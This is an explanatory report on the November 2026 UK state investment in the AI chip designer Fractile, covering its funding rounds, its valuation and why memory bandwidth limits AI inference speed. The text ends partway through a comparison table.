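# UK public investment in the AI chip firm Fractile, November 2026

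## What was announced in November 2026, and what is Fractile?

Fractile is a British company that designs computer chips for running artificial intelligence models. On 11 November 2026 the UK government announced that two public investors, Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank, had invested in it. They joined a much larger group of private investors in a funding round that raised $720 million and valued Fractile at about $7 billion. The company had not yet sold a chip. It expects to launch its first in 2027.

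### The announcement

*Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (Cabinet Office, 2026) put the funding round at more than £500 million and the company's value at more than £5 billion. *UK-backed AI chip startup Fractile hits $7 billion valuation in funding round* (Tabahriti, 2026), a Reuters story, reported a $720 million round, citing Fractile, and a $7 billion valuation, citing a person involved in the deal. The two sets of figures agree, since $720 million is about £539 million and $7 billion is about £5.2 billion at the exchange rate Reuters printed that day. The £500 million includes private money, so it is not the amount the state invested.

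The government launched Sovereign AI in April 2026 with £500 million. It buys stakes in British AI companies and gives them computing time and help with visas. The British Business Bank is the state-owned development bank that finances smaller and growing businesses. It typically does this by putting money into funds that pick the companies, as the law firm Travers Smith's *Britain's Sovereign AI Bet* explains.

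The government gave three reasons for the investment. It said backing British companies would strengthen "sovereign capabilities" (roughly, the country's ability to develop critical technology for itself). It would also reduce reliance on overseas technology, whose supply chains the Cabinet Office called fragile, and support highly skilled jobs and industrial renewal across the country. These reasons reflect an old British complaint, repeated by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, in his statement, that other countries end up with the industries and wealth that come from Britain's scientific ideas.

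The Cabinet Office also credited Sovereign AI's backing of chip designers with safeguarding critical infrastructure and keeping British data secure. That is a stretch for this investment, at least for now, because Fractile has no chip on the market and cannot yet secure anyone's data. Joséphine Kant, the investment partner who spoke for Sovereign AI, was more careful than the ministers. She called Fractile's task ambitious and said its approach had the potential to compete with the best in the world.

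### The company

Walter Goodwin founded Fractile in 2022 while he was a doctoral student at Oxford's Robotics Institute, according to Evertiq's *UK chip startup Fractile raises $720 million in Series C* (2026). His speaker's biography for the RAISE Summit, a technology conference, puts the founding just after the doctorate. He came to chips as a user, through research on building general-purpose robots from early language models and other large AI models. He is still the chief executive.

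Fractile had a second founder, Song Yuhang, another Oxford doctoral student. According to The Star's *Oxford AI star Song Yuhang returns to China* (2026), he dates the company to 2021 and describes himself as its leading founder at the time and its chief technology officer. He left in May 2024 and now teaches at Nanjing University. Pratty's *Chip maker Fractile to invest £100m in UK operations* (2026) cited three people familiar with the situation who said he left after concerns arose over his links to China. Fractile's spokesperson said he left to pursue other technical and business interests. The Star noted that there is no suggestion of misconduct on his part and no accusation that he transferred any intellectual property.

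The firm made its public debut two months after Song left. It had 14 employees and had tested its designs only in computer simulations, Kahn (2024) reported in *Startup with ‘radical’ concept for AI chips emerges from stealth*. By February 2026 it had 70 employees and another 40 posts to fill, according to Computer Weekly's *Fractile expansion demonstrates UK growth opportunity*. Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT that month, put the team at 80. If Fractile has filled those posts, it now employs more than 100 people. The figure could well be higher, because the company raised another $220 million in May 2026 and planned to use part of it to expand its teams in the UK, the US and Taiwan, Verdict reported.

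Fractile's British sites are in London and Bristol. In February 2026 Narayan announced that the company would spend £100 million on them over three years, including on a new engineering facility in Bristol. Fractile will assemble its chips into complete AI systems there, and the facility will also house a testing lab, according to Reuters' *UK chipmaker Fractile plans $136 million boost for AI chip production* (2026). The sum was large for a company that had raised only around £27 million by then, by Quinn's count, and Fractile did not respond when Pratty's publication, Sifted, asked where the money would come from. It has since come from the funding rounds in May and November.

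In the November announcement, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, cited Fractile's plans to expand in Bristol as an example of reindustrialisation. These are presumably the plans the company had made public nine months earlier, before Sovereign AI existed as a working fund. The timing matters for the jobs claim because the idea of a Bristol site predates the November investment, although the new money may well make the plans easier to carry out or allow something bigger.

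### What the chips are for

An AI language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions or more. During training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. After that, the weights stay fixed. Running the finished model to produce an answer is called inference, and it happens every time someone asks a chatbot a question or gives an AI agent a task.

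A language model processes and generates text in tokens, small units that are often only part of a word. It normally generates them in order, and each new token depends on the ones before it, so a long answer takes a long time. Fractile set out to reduce that time. Evertiq quotes the company as saying that its founding bet was that the most capable AI systems would eventually be limited by the time they take to produce useful outputs, and that only radically different hardware would fix this. Its chips are for inference, not training.

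An ordinary processor, or central processing unit (CPU), does a computer's arithmetic largely one step at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) does many calculations at once. Chip companies developed GPUs in the late 1990s for video games and design software. Kahn explains that the same parallelism turned out to suit neural networks, the kind of software that modern AI runs on. The American company Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and Fractile hopes to take some of it.

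A processor must read the weights from memory before it can calculate with them. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes it can read per second. If the bandwidth is low compared with the speed of the arithmetic, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

Engineers have several kinds of memory to choose from:

- DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. It is dense and cheap, but the charge leaks away, so the chip has to keep refreshing it.
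- SRAM builds each bit out of transistors on the processor itself, which makes it fast but uses far more area per bit.
- HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is DRAM in stacks that sit beside the processor, and most leading AI chips use it.

In early 2025, Goodwin described a design based on SRAM in an interview with Flaherty (*CEO interview*). Fractile has since switched to DRAM, and the design it now describes puts the DRAM directly on top of the processor.

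### What Fractile plans to sell

Fractile intends to sell more than a chip. Goodwin told Flaherty that the chip and its software were the core product, but that the company was also drawing up reference designs (blueprints customers can copy or adapt) for everything up to a full rack of servers. He expected the big cloud companies to have their own ideas about racks and did not want to tie them to his. Fractile's plans seem to have grown since then. The Bristol site is supposed to produce complete systems, and by November Phil Chambers, a partner at the private investor Balderton, was praising Fractile for owning every layer from the silicon to its own machine-learning research.

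The software may matter as much as the hardware. Nvidia's hold on the market rests partly on CUDA, the programming system developers use to run its GPUs, and Kahn notes that some earlier challengers spent too little on software to win those developers over. Goodwin answered that Fractile had built its own software alongside the chip, and that it could be simpler than CUDA because it would not have to work around hardware made for other purposes. Outside developers can judge this once they have a chip to program.

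Fractile designs chips but doesn't manufacture them, so it is misleading to call it a chip manufacturer or a chipmaker, as news stories often do. A chip designer works out the circuits down to the position of each component, then sends the finished design to a factory, a step that engineers call tape-out. Companies that manufacture chips for other firms are called foundries. Their plants cost billions of dollars, and most of the advanced ones are in Asia. Nvidia and Arm, the Cambridge company whose technology is in billions of devices, both built their businesses on design. Tabahriti points out that Britain's semiconductor manufacturing remains small next to that of the US and Asia.

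The work Fractile has announced for its British sites is design, testing and the assembly of chips into systems. It does not include fabrication, the step in which a factory builds the circuits on a silicon wafer. Reynolds was therefore using "make" broadly when saying the funding would boost Britain's ability to "make the chips" at home.

Fractile told Reuters in November that it would launch its first commercial chip in 2027. In February, Computer Weekly had reported that the company aimed to have its chips ready in 2026. The two dates are compatible if "ready" meant a finished design or a first working sample. If it meant a product, the schedule has slipped by some months, which would be normal in an industry where, according to Kahn, a new design takes at least two years to reach full production. *London’s Fractile raises $720M for memory-first AI chips and hits $7B valuation* (Stanciuc,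 2026) reports that as of November the company has technology and prototypes, but nobody has yet seen the promised gains in a production chip.

### What the investors bought

Investors in Fractile bought equity, or shares in the company. A young company that spends more than it earns usually raises money in rounds. In each round it creates new shares and sells them to a group of investors at one agreed price, and the cash goes into the business. Rounds are named by letter, and in November Fractile completed its Series C, which is usually the third large round. The investors get no interest and no promise of repayment. They make money if they can later sell the shares for more than they paid, and they can lose their whole investment if the company fails.

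The $7 billion is a post-money valuation, which is the price of a share in the round multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones. It therefore includes the $720 million just raised, so the investors valued the business before the round at about $6.3 billion. If the whole $720 million went on new shares, the buyers together now own a little over 10% of Fractile. The valuation applies to the whole company a price that a fairly small group agreed for about a tenth of it.

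The government has a stake in an unproven technology, at a price set in a private round, as part of an industrial policy. The technology, the investment and the policy could each succeed while the others fail. The chips might work as Goodwin hopes and still give a poor return to investors who bought in at a $7 billion valuation. The shares might rise on enthusiasm for AI hardware before anyone has run a large model on Fractile's chips, and the taxpayer could then profit from a design that later fails. Or the chips and the shares could both do well while foreign factories make every chip and foreign companies buy most of them. The government would then have made a good investment but gained only part of the independence it said it wanted.

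## Who put up the money, and how did Fractile reach a $7 billion valuation?

Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank were late investors in Fractile. By November 2026, others had been buying its shares for more than two years, and the reported investments total about $980 million. Fractile raised all but $40 million of that in two rounds six months apart, and its valuation rose about sevenfold between them.

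| When | Amount | Main investors | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 (seed round) | $15 million | Kindred Capital, NATO Innovation Fund, Oxford Science Enterprises | no figure |
| By February 2026 | $22.5 million | the same three | no figure |
| May 2026 (Series B) | $220 million | Accel, Factorial Funds, Founders Fund | about $1 billion |
| November 2026 (Series C) | $720 million | Thrive Capital, Founders Fund, Lightspeed, Redpoint | about $7 billion |

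### From the seed round to the Series B

Fractile made its public debut in July 2024, when it announced a seed round, usually a new company's first substantial sale of shares, of $15 million (£12 million). According to the announcement, which Semiconductor Digest printed, three investors led the round together: Kindred Capital, a London venture capital firm; Oxford Science Enterprises, which backs companies that grow out of research at the University of Oxford; and the NATO Innovation Fund, which invests for governments in the alliance, including the UK's. Several people who had built British technology companies also invested their own money, among them Hermann Hauser, a co-founder of Arm, and Amar Shah, a co-founder of the self-driving car company Wayve. Counting some earlier money, Fractile had raised $17.5 million by then.

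*Chip maker Fractile in talks to raise $200m at unicorn valuation* (Dharampal-Hornby, 2026) reports that the same three lead investors later added $22.5 million. That brought the total to $40 million, or about £30 million, close to the £27 million Quinn counted in February 2026. This would pay for engineers and simulations, but probably not for putting an advanced chip into production.

By the end of March Fractile was seeking $200 million at a $1 billion valuation, and the Financial Times reported that it was talking to Accel and Oxford Science Enterprises. On 13 May it announced a $220 million Series B led by Accel, Factorial Funds and Founders Fund. *Latham Advises Lead Investors on Fractile’s US$220 Million Funding Round* (2026), a notice from the lead investors' law firm, Latham & Watkins, lists six other firms that took part, including Conviction, Felicis and 8VC, alongside existing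 investors.

In May, Goodwin pitched Fractile as a way to cut waiting time. He said language models were already writing up to 100 million tokens to work on a single hard problem, according to Tech.eu's *UK AI chip startup Fractile raises $220M*. At about 40 tokens per second, the speed he gave as typical of existing chips, that takes about 29 days. A company that could cut that to a few days would offer AI developers a speedup they can't get by buying more of the same chips, at least if the work has to happen in sequence.

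Bloomberg put the valuation in that round at around $1 billion, but it is unclear whether this included the new cash. The Series B investors bought 22% of Fractile if it did, and about 18% if it did not. Either way, they got roughly twice as much of the company as the Series C investors later did, for less than a third of the money.

### The Series C

Dina (2026), in *Fractile in talks to raise at a $6.5bn valuation*, relayed a Bloomberg report of 19 August, three months after the Series B, that Fractile was in advanced talks to raise about $600 million at a much higher pre-money valuation of $6.5 billion (the value of the business before the new cash goes in). Bloomberg's sources said some of the $600 million came from investors who had paid a lower price.

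Nexithon Technologies' *Fractile's $720M Series C and the UK bid for AI inference silicon* (2026) cites filings at Companies House, the British company register, for £577 million of Series C shares issued between 9 September and 23 October. That is about $774 million, more than the announced $720 million, so Fractile had apparently sold the whole round almost three weeks before ministers announced it.

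Nexithon Technologies notes that Fractile has not explained the extra $54 million. The cheaper shares in Bloomberg's report may explain part of it. Investors sometimes pay a start-up in advance and get discounted shares when the next round closes. Those shares would appear in the filings, but a company might leave the advance out when it announces how much new money it has raised. This is a guess, and the gap is only about 7%.

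The lead investors in a round negotiate the price and usually invest the most, and the others then join on similar terms. Thrive Capital, Founders Fund, Lightspeed and Redpoint, all American firms, led the Series C. Founders Fund had also co-led the Series B, so it already owned shares that would rise in value with the new price. The other three were new to Fractile. The two British public investors did not lead the round, so they presumably accepted the price that the American firms had agreed with the company.

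Evertiq gives the longest list of non-lead investors that comes from Fractile itself. Most of them are American too, including the asset managers BlackRock and T. Rowe Price, Bain Capital Ventures, SV Angel, the individual investor Elad Gil, and CapitalG, which belongs to Google's parent, Alphabet. Georgian and Shopify Ventures are Canadian. DST Global is an international technology investor. The British investors are Balderton and 20VC, both London venture firms, plus Sovereign AI and the British Business Bank. Nexithon Technologies also lists Kindred and Cocoa, two London firms from the seed round, among the returning investors.

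British investors are a minority by number and very likely by money, though the investor lists don't give amounts. Two British firms and a NATO fund led the seed round and supplied the $22.5 million that followed it, but American firms led the Series B and Series C. In its announcement, the Cabinet Office named CapitalG, Lightspeed and Redpoint as fellow investors but left out Thrive and Founders Fund, two of the four firms that led the deal.

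BlackRock and T. Rowe Price mostly manage publicly traded shares, and they tend to buy into private companies they expect to go public soon. *Fractile Raised $720 Million in a Series C* (2026), a news story from the hedge fund database HedgeCo, says their participation suggests that such investors are crowding into AI hardware again. It also warns that rounds this large, in companies without revenue, concentrate a fund's risk in a few investments.

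### Which figures are confirmed?

Fractile has publicly confirmed only the $720 million it raised, not the $7 billion valuation. It gave Reuters the amount raised, and Goodwin repeated it in a LinkedIn post, according to EconoTimes' *UK Public Funds Back Fractile in AI Chip Round Above £500 Million* (2026). Reuters got the valuation from a person involved in the deal, and the Financial Times got it from people familiar with the deal, as Stanciuc reports.

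The best on-the-record evidence for the valuation is therefore the Cabinet Office's "over £5 billion", because the government speaks for two of the investors. At the exchange rate Reuters gave, $1 to £0.7492, £5 billion is about $6.67 billion, so the reported $7 billion is consistent with the Cabinet Office's figure.

The $6.5 billion valuation from August comes to only £4.87 billion, so it cannot be the figure the government meant. It makes sense as the value before the new investment. Adding $720 million gives $7.22 billion, which reporters could fairly round to $7 billion. However, the Telegraph was still reporting a valuation of $6.5 billion the week before the announcement, according to Telecompaper's *UK Sovereign AI Fund invests in AI chip start-up Fractile*. The same story said Sovereign AI was investing hundreds of millions of pounds, which is hard to believe because the fund's website,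 *Backing British AI Startups*, advertises investments of at most £20 million.

### How much of Fractile did the investors buy?

If the whole $720 million went on new shares at the $7 billion post-money valuation, the buyers together got 10.3% of the company, on top of any stakes they already held. The stakes of shareholders who bought nothing in the round would shrink in proportion, so one who had 10% before it would now have about 9%.

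The Series C investors' true stake may be somewhat higher. If the Companies House total is right and every buyer paid full price, $774 million bought about 11.1% of the company. Discounts would raise the stake further. For example, if $100 million of the $720 million was invested at half price, it bought as many shares as $200 million would have at full price, and the group owns 11.7%. No plausible adjustment of this kind brings the investors close to control of the company, although large investors often negotiate board seats or vetoes that give them more influence than their stake alone would.

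The sevenfold rise also overstates the shares' gain, because about $6.3 billion of the $7 billion is the value of the business and the rest is cash from the latest round. If the $1 billion valuation in May already included the cash raised then, the shares rose to about 6.3 times their May price in six months. If it did not, the starting value was $1.22 billion and the shares rose to about 5.1 times that price. At the higher multiple, $10 million invested in May was worth $63 million on paper by November.

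### What does the valuation measure?

Fractile's $7 billion valuation is based on the price one group of investors paid for about a tenth of the company at one point in time. Nobody offered $7 billion for the whole company, and Fractile does not have that much to spend.

The investors who buy into a private round are also the ones who are optimistic about the company. On a stock exchange, people who think a share is overpriced can sell it or bet against it, which lowers the price. An investor who thought $7 billion was too much for Fractile could only stay out, which has no effect on the valuation once the company has found enough other buyers.

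Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything if the company is sold cheaply. If the Series C shares carry that right, each is worth more than a share held by an employee, and multiplying its price by the total number of shares overstates the company's value.

Such a valuation can also go badly out of date, because it isn't updated until the company sells shares again. Rothschild & Co (2026) cites estimates by the data firm PitchBook that American start-ups which last raised money in 2021, near the peak of an earlier boom, are now worth 68% less on average. A fall of that size would reduce Fractile's value to about $2.2 billion. Investors who bought in May would still have more than doubled their money, but the taxpayer, who bought in November, would have made a loss.

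A sensible investor could accept the $7 billion valuation while thinking that Fractile will probably fail. Cerebras, an American company that also makes AI chips, went public in May 2026 at a value above $56 billion, according to Nexithon Technologies. If Fractile would end up worth either $56 billion or nothing, $7 billion would be a fair price at a one-in-eight chance of success. In practice, the chance would need to be higher because investors have to wait for years and later rounds will dilute their shares, but it could still be below 50%.

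### Why did the price rise so fast?

Investors' public statements do not explain why Fractile's valuation rose so fast. Balderton's Phil Chambers said that the stacked memory and Fractile's control of every layer let it deliver both speed and scale. Leandros Kalisperas, the British Business Bank's chief investment officer, said the chips should work faster and at greater capacity, and that the bank was backing the company at a critical stage of its growth. These reasons for investing would also have applied in May, when investors were paying about a sixth as much for a share.

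Fractile's own argument hardly changed either. Its November post repeated, almost word for word, the passage from Goodwin's May post about betting everything on new hardware to make speed affordable. The main addition was a description of the stacked-memory design.

Dina attributes the jump in price to an initial agreement by Anthropic, the American AI developer, to buy about $250 million of Fractile's chips. Besides bringing in revenue, an order like that gives investors some evidence that the design is sound, because an AI developer has its own experts and good reasons to examine a chip closely before committing to it. But $250 million of sales, before costs, cannot by itself support a rise of more than $5 billion in Fractile's valuation. The investors must be assuming that much larger orders will follow, from Anthropic or others.

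The prices of other AI chip companies probably helped Fractile reach its valuation. At the time of Fractile's seed round, Fortune (2024) listed Groq and Cerebras among the many companies trying to compete with Nvidia. By the Series C, Cerebras had gone public and Nvidia had licensed Groq's technology, so investors had seen that backing a challenger could pay off. Nexithon Technologies also cites two private rivals, Etched, which raised money at a $21 billion valuation, and Olix, at $3.3 billion. Next to these, $7 billion for Fractile looks ordinary. But if investors have overpaid for the whole group, each inflated valuation makes the next look reasonable, and the comparison can't show whether Fractile is worth $7 billion.

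The size of the round is easier to explain than the valuation. HedgeCo reports that investors expect the money to bring the first chips and systems to customers, with production increasing in the second half of 2027. Fractile therefore has to pay for manufacturing before it has much income from sales, and $40 million or even $260 million might not have been enough. The high valuation let Fractile raise the money while giving up only about a tenth of the company.

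## Why does memory limit how fast an AI model can answer?

For every token a language model generates, the chip running it has to read billions of weights from memory but does very little arithmetic with each one. When the chip serves a single user, reading the weights takes far longer than the arithmetic. Fractile's business depends on this, because faster memory would be of little use if arithmetic were the bottleneck.

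### Generating one token

Suppose a chatbot has written 500 tokens of an answer. To produce token 501, the chip works through the model's layers in order. In each layer it reads the weights, multiplies them by the numbers that represent the latest token, adds up the products, and sends the result to the next layer. After the last layer, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software picks one.

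Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each layer has several alternative blocks of weights ("experts") and uses only a few of them for any one token. The chip has to read only the weights used for that token, called the active weights. Mixtral 8×7B, for example, has 46.7 billion weights, but only 12.9 billion are active per token, according to Patel and Singh's *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

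The chip must also read the KV cache. Each layer of the model compares the latest token with the earlier ones to work out which of them matter, using two sets of numbers for each earlier token, a key and a value. The chip stores these in the cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them every time. In Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, each token adds a key and a value in each of 32 layers, and each key or value contains 8 groups of 128 numbers, at 2 bytes per number. That is about 131 kilobytes per token (2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes). Patel and Singh calculate that the cache reaches 17.2 GB at 128,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, while the model's weights take up 16 GB. By then the chip is reading about twice as much per token as it did at the start, so the model can run at only about half the speed.

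The chip can't start on token 502 until it has token 501, because token 501 is part of the input.

Reading the prompt is different because the whole prompt exists before the model starts, so the chip can read a layer's weights once and apply them to thousands of tokens together. Computing power often limits this phase, which Ma and Patterson compare to training in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026). For many services, generating the answer is the bigger job. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, assigns ten times as many servers to generation as to reading prompts, according to *Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), a study by Davies, Crago and colleagues from Nvidia's research arm.

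### The speed limit for one user

Since the chip has to read the active weights and the KV cache once per token, its memory sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

To run a hypothetical model with 40 GB of active weights and a 10 GB cache, a chip must read 50 GB from memory for each token. A chip with a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second (TB/s) needs 6.25 milliseconds to read that much, so it can generate at most 160 tokens per second. Doubling the speed of its arithmetic would not raise that limit. To reach 1,200 tokens per second, the speed Fractile says AI needs, the chip would need a bandwidth of 60 TB/s.

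Nvidia's current flagship GPU, Rubin, has a specified bandwidth of 19.2 TB/s, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026). At that bandwidth, the hypothetical model could run at up to 384 tokens per second on one Rubin, about a third of the way to 1,200. Nvidia had originally promised 22 TB/s, which Wccftech put at 2.8 times the bandwidth of Rubin's predecessor, Blackwell, so the 8 TB/s chip in the example is roughly a Blackwell. Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month by the start of December, according to 박's *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (2026).

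Real chips run below the ceiling, sometimes far below it. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed small models serving one user on four Nvidia GPUs. With a short context, the L4, a cheap and fairly slow GPU, reached 81% of its ceiling. The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but reached only 27% of its ceiling, so it was only about four times as fast as the L4.

Chen blames the time the main processor takes to launch each small step of the calculation, which is the same however fast the memory is. Recording the steps once and replaying them made the H100 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster, as expected if launch delays are a cause. But the H100 still reached only about a third of its ceiling, so launch delays can't fully explain the gap. Fixed delays should affect larger models less, because the chip reads more data in each step.

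### Is the limit memory or computing?

Engineers explain this limit using arithmetic intensity, the number of operations a chip performs per byte it reads from memory. When a model with one-byte weights generates a token for one user, the chip uses each weight for one multiplication and one addition, so the intensity is about 2 operations per byte.

The roofline model then gives the fastest speed a chip can reach:

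operations per second = the smaller of (peak computing speed) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

On a graph, the limit rises with intensity while memory is the constraint, then goes flat once computing speed becomes the constraint. The bend is where intensity equals the peak computing speed divided by the bandwidth.

Davies and colleagues modelled a chip equivalent to about half a Blackwell GPU, with a peak of 2.25 quadrillion operations per second and a memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s. It must do about 560 operations per byte to reach that peak. At 2 operations per byte, it can do only 8 trillion operations per second, less than 0.4% of its peak. A GPU's advertised computing speed is therefore mostly irrelevant to a buyer who wants fast answers. Computing speed does limit how fast the chip processes a 1,000-token prompt, because it uses each weight a thousand times as often, which raises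 the ratio to about 2,000 operations per byte.

### Sharing the weights among users

Generating text on a chip that uses less than 1% of its computing power is expensive. Operators use more of that power by batching, which means generating tokens for many users in the same step. The chip reads the weights once and applies them to everyone's latest token. It still has to read each user's KV cache separately, because each conversation is different.

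With ten users, the invented model needs 40 GB of weights and 100 GB of caches per step. At 8 TB/s that takes 17.5 milliseconds, so each user gets 57 tokens per second instead of 160, but the chip produces 571 in total. The cost per token falls by about 70%, and nobody's answer arrives any sooner. (With a mixture-of-experts model the saving is more complicated, because different users need different experts and the chip ends up reading more of the weights.)

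Long conversations use up much of this benefit. Davies and colleagues calculate that Llama 3 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, needs 15.75 GB of cache for one user with 64,000 tokens of context. For 32 users, the cache takes up 504 GB, more than the weights do at one byte each. On 128 of the modelled chips, the system's maximum output across all users fell from 337,000 tokens per second with 4,000 tokens of context to 16,000 tokens per second with 128,000 tokens of context.

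In the same model, the 128 chips could give a single user 776 tokens per second. When they served as many users as their memory could hold, each user got 28 tokens per second, but the chips produced over 400 times as many tokens in total. An operator would therefore have to charge far more per token for the faster service.

The 40 tokens per second that Goodwin gives as typical of existing chips is probably the result of sharing chips between users to save money, rather than the fastest those chips can go. Each modelled chip has 96 GB of memory and takes about 24 milliseconds to read all of it. If users' caches fill the memory, the chip has to read nearly all of it at every step, so each user gets about 42 tokens per second. Most of the fully loaded systems in the study run at 42 or 43. A Rubin chip with its 288 GB of memory full, reading at 19.2 TB/s, would give each user about 67.

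### Ways around the limit

An operator can speed up one user's answer by splitting each layer of the model across many chips. Each chip reads only its own part, so the chips' memory bandwidths add up. In the performance model by Davies and colleagues, Llama 3 405B runs at 86 tokens per second on 8 chips and 776 on 128. The speed rises only ninefold with sixteen times as many chips because they have to stop and combine their results within each layer. The study assumes three such stops per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds in a large system. Across Llama 3 405B's 126 layers, the stops add 0.57 milliseconds to every token, however fast the memory is.

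These assumptions allow a rough test of whether Nvidia's hardware could reach Fractile's 1,200 tokens per second. A rack of 72 Rubins has a combined bandwidth of 1,400 TB/s, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Módosultak az NVIDIA Vera Rubin specifikációi* (2026), so it could read 405 GB of weights in 0.29 milliseconds. Adding the 0.57 milliseconds of stops gives 0.86 milliseconds per token, or about 1,170 tokens per second.

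In theory, an Nvidia rack serving only one person could almost reach Fractile's target with a very large model. In practice it would probably fall well short, given what Chen measured on a single H100, and few customers could afford a rack to themselves. But the theoretical speed suggests that cost is a bigger obstacle than physics. Goodwin describes the problem as making speed "viable at scale", which fits this better than saying that existing chips can't go fast.

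The calculation also shows that Fractile has to improve more than memory. Infinitely fast memory would raise the rack's speed to only about 1,760 tokens per second, because the stops would still take 0.57 milliseconds. However, Ma and Patterson point out that if each chip has more memory bandwidth and capacity, an operator needs fewer chips and loses less time on communication.

Another option is to store each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the data the chip has to read to about a quarter, which in theory makes generation almost four times as fast. Chen tried this on the L4 with three software packages. The time per token fell from 62.3 milliseconds to 17.4 with the best package, a 3.6-fold speed-up, but only to 45.2 and 59.4 with the others. Developers can't keep reducing the number of bits, because a model loses accuracy if its weights have too few. Nvidia already advertises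 Rubin's speed for 4-bit numbers.

Speculative decoding gets several tokens from one reading of the weights. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together, much as it would read a prompt. It keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects. If each check yields three tokens on average, the invented model's ceiling rises from 160 to 480 tokens per second, before accounting for drafting time. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. It also tends to shrink in large batches, because checking drafts requires spare computing power that batching already uses.

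All of these methods also work on Nvidia's chips, so Fractile's chips have to beat GPUs that use them. Some would also make Fractile's chips faster. Davies and colleagues conclude that hardware alone could take large models past 2,000 tokens per second for one user, but that reaching 10,000 would also require better algorithms or smaller models.

### Has memory fallen 25,000-fold behind?

According to Stanciuc, Goodwin starts the case for new hardware by saying that chips' computing performance has grown about a millionfold over the past 25 years, while memory bandwidth has grown only about 40-fold, a 25,000-fold difference.

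Goodwin's bandwidth figure is too low for AI chips. Ma and Patterson report that the bandwidth of Nvidia's GPUs grew 17-fold between 2012 and 2022. It grew another 5.7-fold from the H100 of 2022, at 3.35 TB/s, to Rubin. That is nearly 100-fold growth in 14 years, more than double the growth Goodwin gives for 25 years. His figure may describe ordinary memory modules rather than HBM, but this is a guess.

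The millionfold growth in computing is more plausible. The rival chip company d-Matrix says that computing performance triples every two years while bandwidth grows 1.6-fold, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). At those rates, computing performance would grow about 920,000-fold over 25 years and bandwidth about 360-fold. Ma and Patterson's figures for 2012 to 2022 imply much less growth in computing, but they measure 64-bit arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations. AI chips have gained extra speed by using numbers with fewer bits.

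| Basis for the estimate | Computing, 25 years | Bandwidth, 25 years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodwin's claim | 1,000,000× | 40× | 25,000 |
| d-Matrix's rates, extended to 25 years | 920,000× | 360× | 2,600 |
| Ma and Patterson's rates, extended to 25 years | 57,000× | 1,200× | 48 |

Goodwin is right that memory has fallen behind, but he probably exaggerates the gap by a factor of ten or more. His competitor d-Matrix also markets its chips as a solution to the memory bottleneck, so it has an incentive to make the problem look large. Yet the rates it gives imply a gap only about a tenth of his figure.

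Fractile could make a better argument from prices. Ma and Patterson found that a unit of HBM bandwidth cost 35% more in 2025 than in 2023, while the cost of a unit of ordinary DRAM bandwidth fell by more than half between 2022 and 2025. *The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) attributes HBM's high cost mainly to the difficulty of stacking memory chips and wiring them together. Nvidia can keep adding bandwidth, but each increase is harder and more expensive to make. That gives Fractile an opening if it has a cheaper way to add bandwidth.

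### Does the work need one long chain?

Goodwin's 100-million-token job, which takes 29 days at 40 tokens per second, would fit into a day at about 1,200, he wrote in a blog post that BusinessCloud quoted. The arithmetic is right, since at that speed the job takes about 23 hours. (The tenfold speed-up he has claimed since then would bring the job down to about three days.)

However, thirty copies of the model running in parallel at 40 tokens per second each would also produce 100 million tokens in 23 hours, on chips already for sale. Fractile's advantage therefore depends on how much of the work has to happen in sequence.

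Any model is unlikely to write 100 million tokens as one unbroken text. Even for a small model like Llama 3 8B, the KV cache would grow to about 13 TB, and the chip would have to read all of it for every new token. Unless a model compresses or discards most of its cache, it has to split the job into shorter stretches and carry notes from one to the next. Some stretches depend on the results of earlier ones, and others could run at the same time.

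Tasks differ in how much of the work must be done in sequence. Translating a thousand contracts, looking for the same bug in every file of a program or trying many unrelated approaches to a proof can run in parallel. Debugging is mostly sequential, because the result of each test determines what to try next. A long derivation is also mostly sequential, as is a conversation in which someone is waiting for the reply. Reasoning models have made that wait longer, because they may generate thousands of tokens of working before the first word of the answer. Low latency isn't necessary when nobody is waiting, Ma and Patterson note, so the operator of an overnight job can choose the cheapest tokens.

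Even when the tokens do form a single chain, an AI agent also spends time on things like running programs and waiting for websites or people to respond. If these take up a tenth of a 30-day job, generating tokens thirty times as fast cuts the job to about four days rather than one. Goodwin's examples of potential uses for fast inference include drug and materials discovery, where laboratory experiments would probably take much more than a tenth of the time.

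## How would stacking memory on the processor make it faster?

When DRAM sits directly above or below the processor instead of beside it, the two chips can have about a hundred times as many connections as HBM allows, and each connection is much shorter. More data can then reach the processor every second, and each bit takes less energy to move. The memory cells are the same kind as in HBM and are no faster.

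### SRAM, HBM and stacked DRAM compared

The best documented example of stacked DRAM is Raptor, from Fractile's American rival d-Matrix. The company described it in August 2026 at Hot Chips, an annual chip-design conference, and plans to launch it in 2027. The table below compares it with Nvidia's Rubin, which uses HBM, and Nvidia's LP30, which came from its deal with Groq and uses only SRAM. The LP30's capacity and bandwidth come from Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The energy figures are d-Matrix's own, as reported in ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Raptor 3D-DRAM Accelerator for Generative Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). A picojoule (pJ) is a trillionth of a joule.

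| | SRAM (LP30) | HBM (Rubin) | Stacked DRAM (Raptor card) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 0.5 GB | 288 GB | 32 GB |
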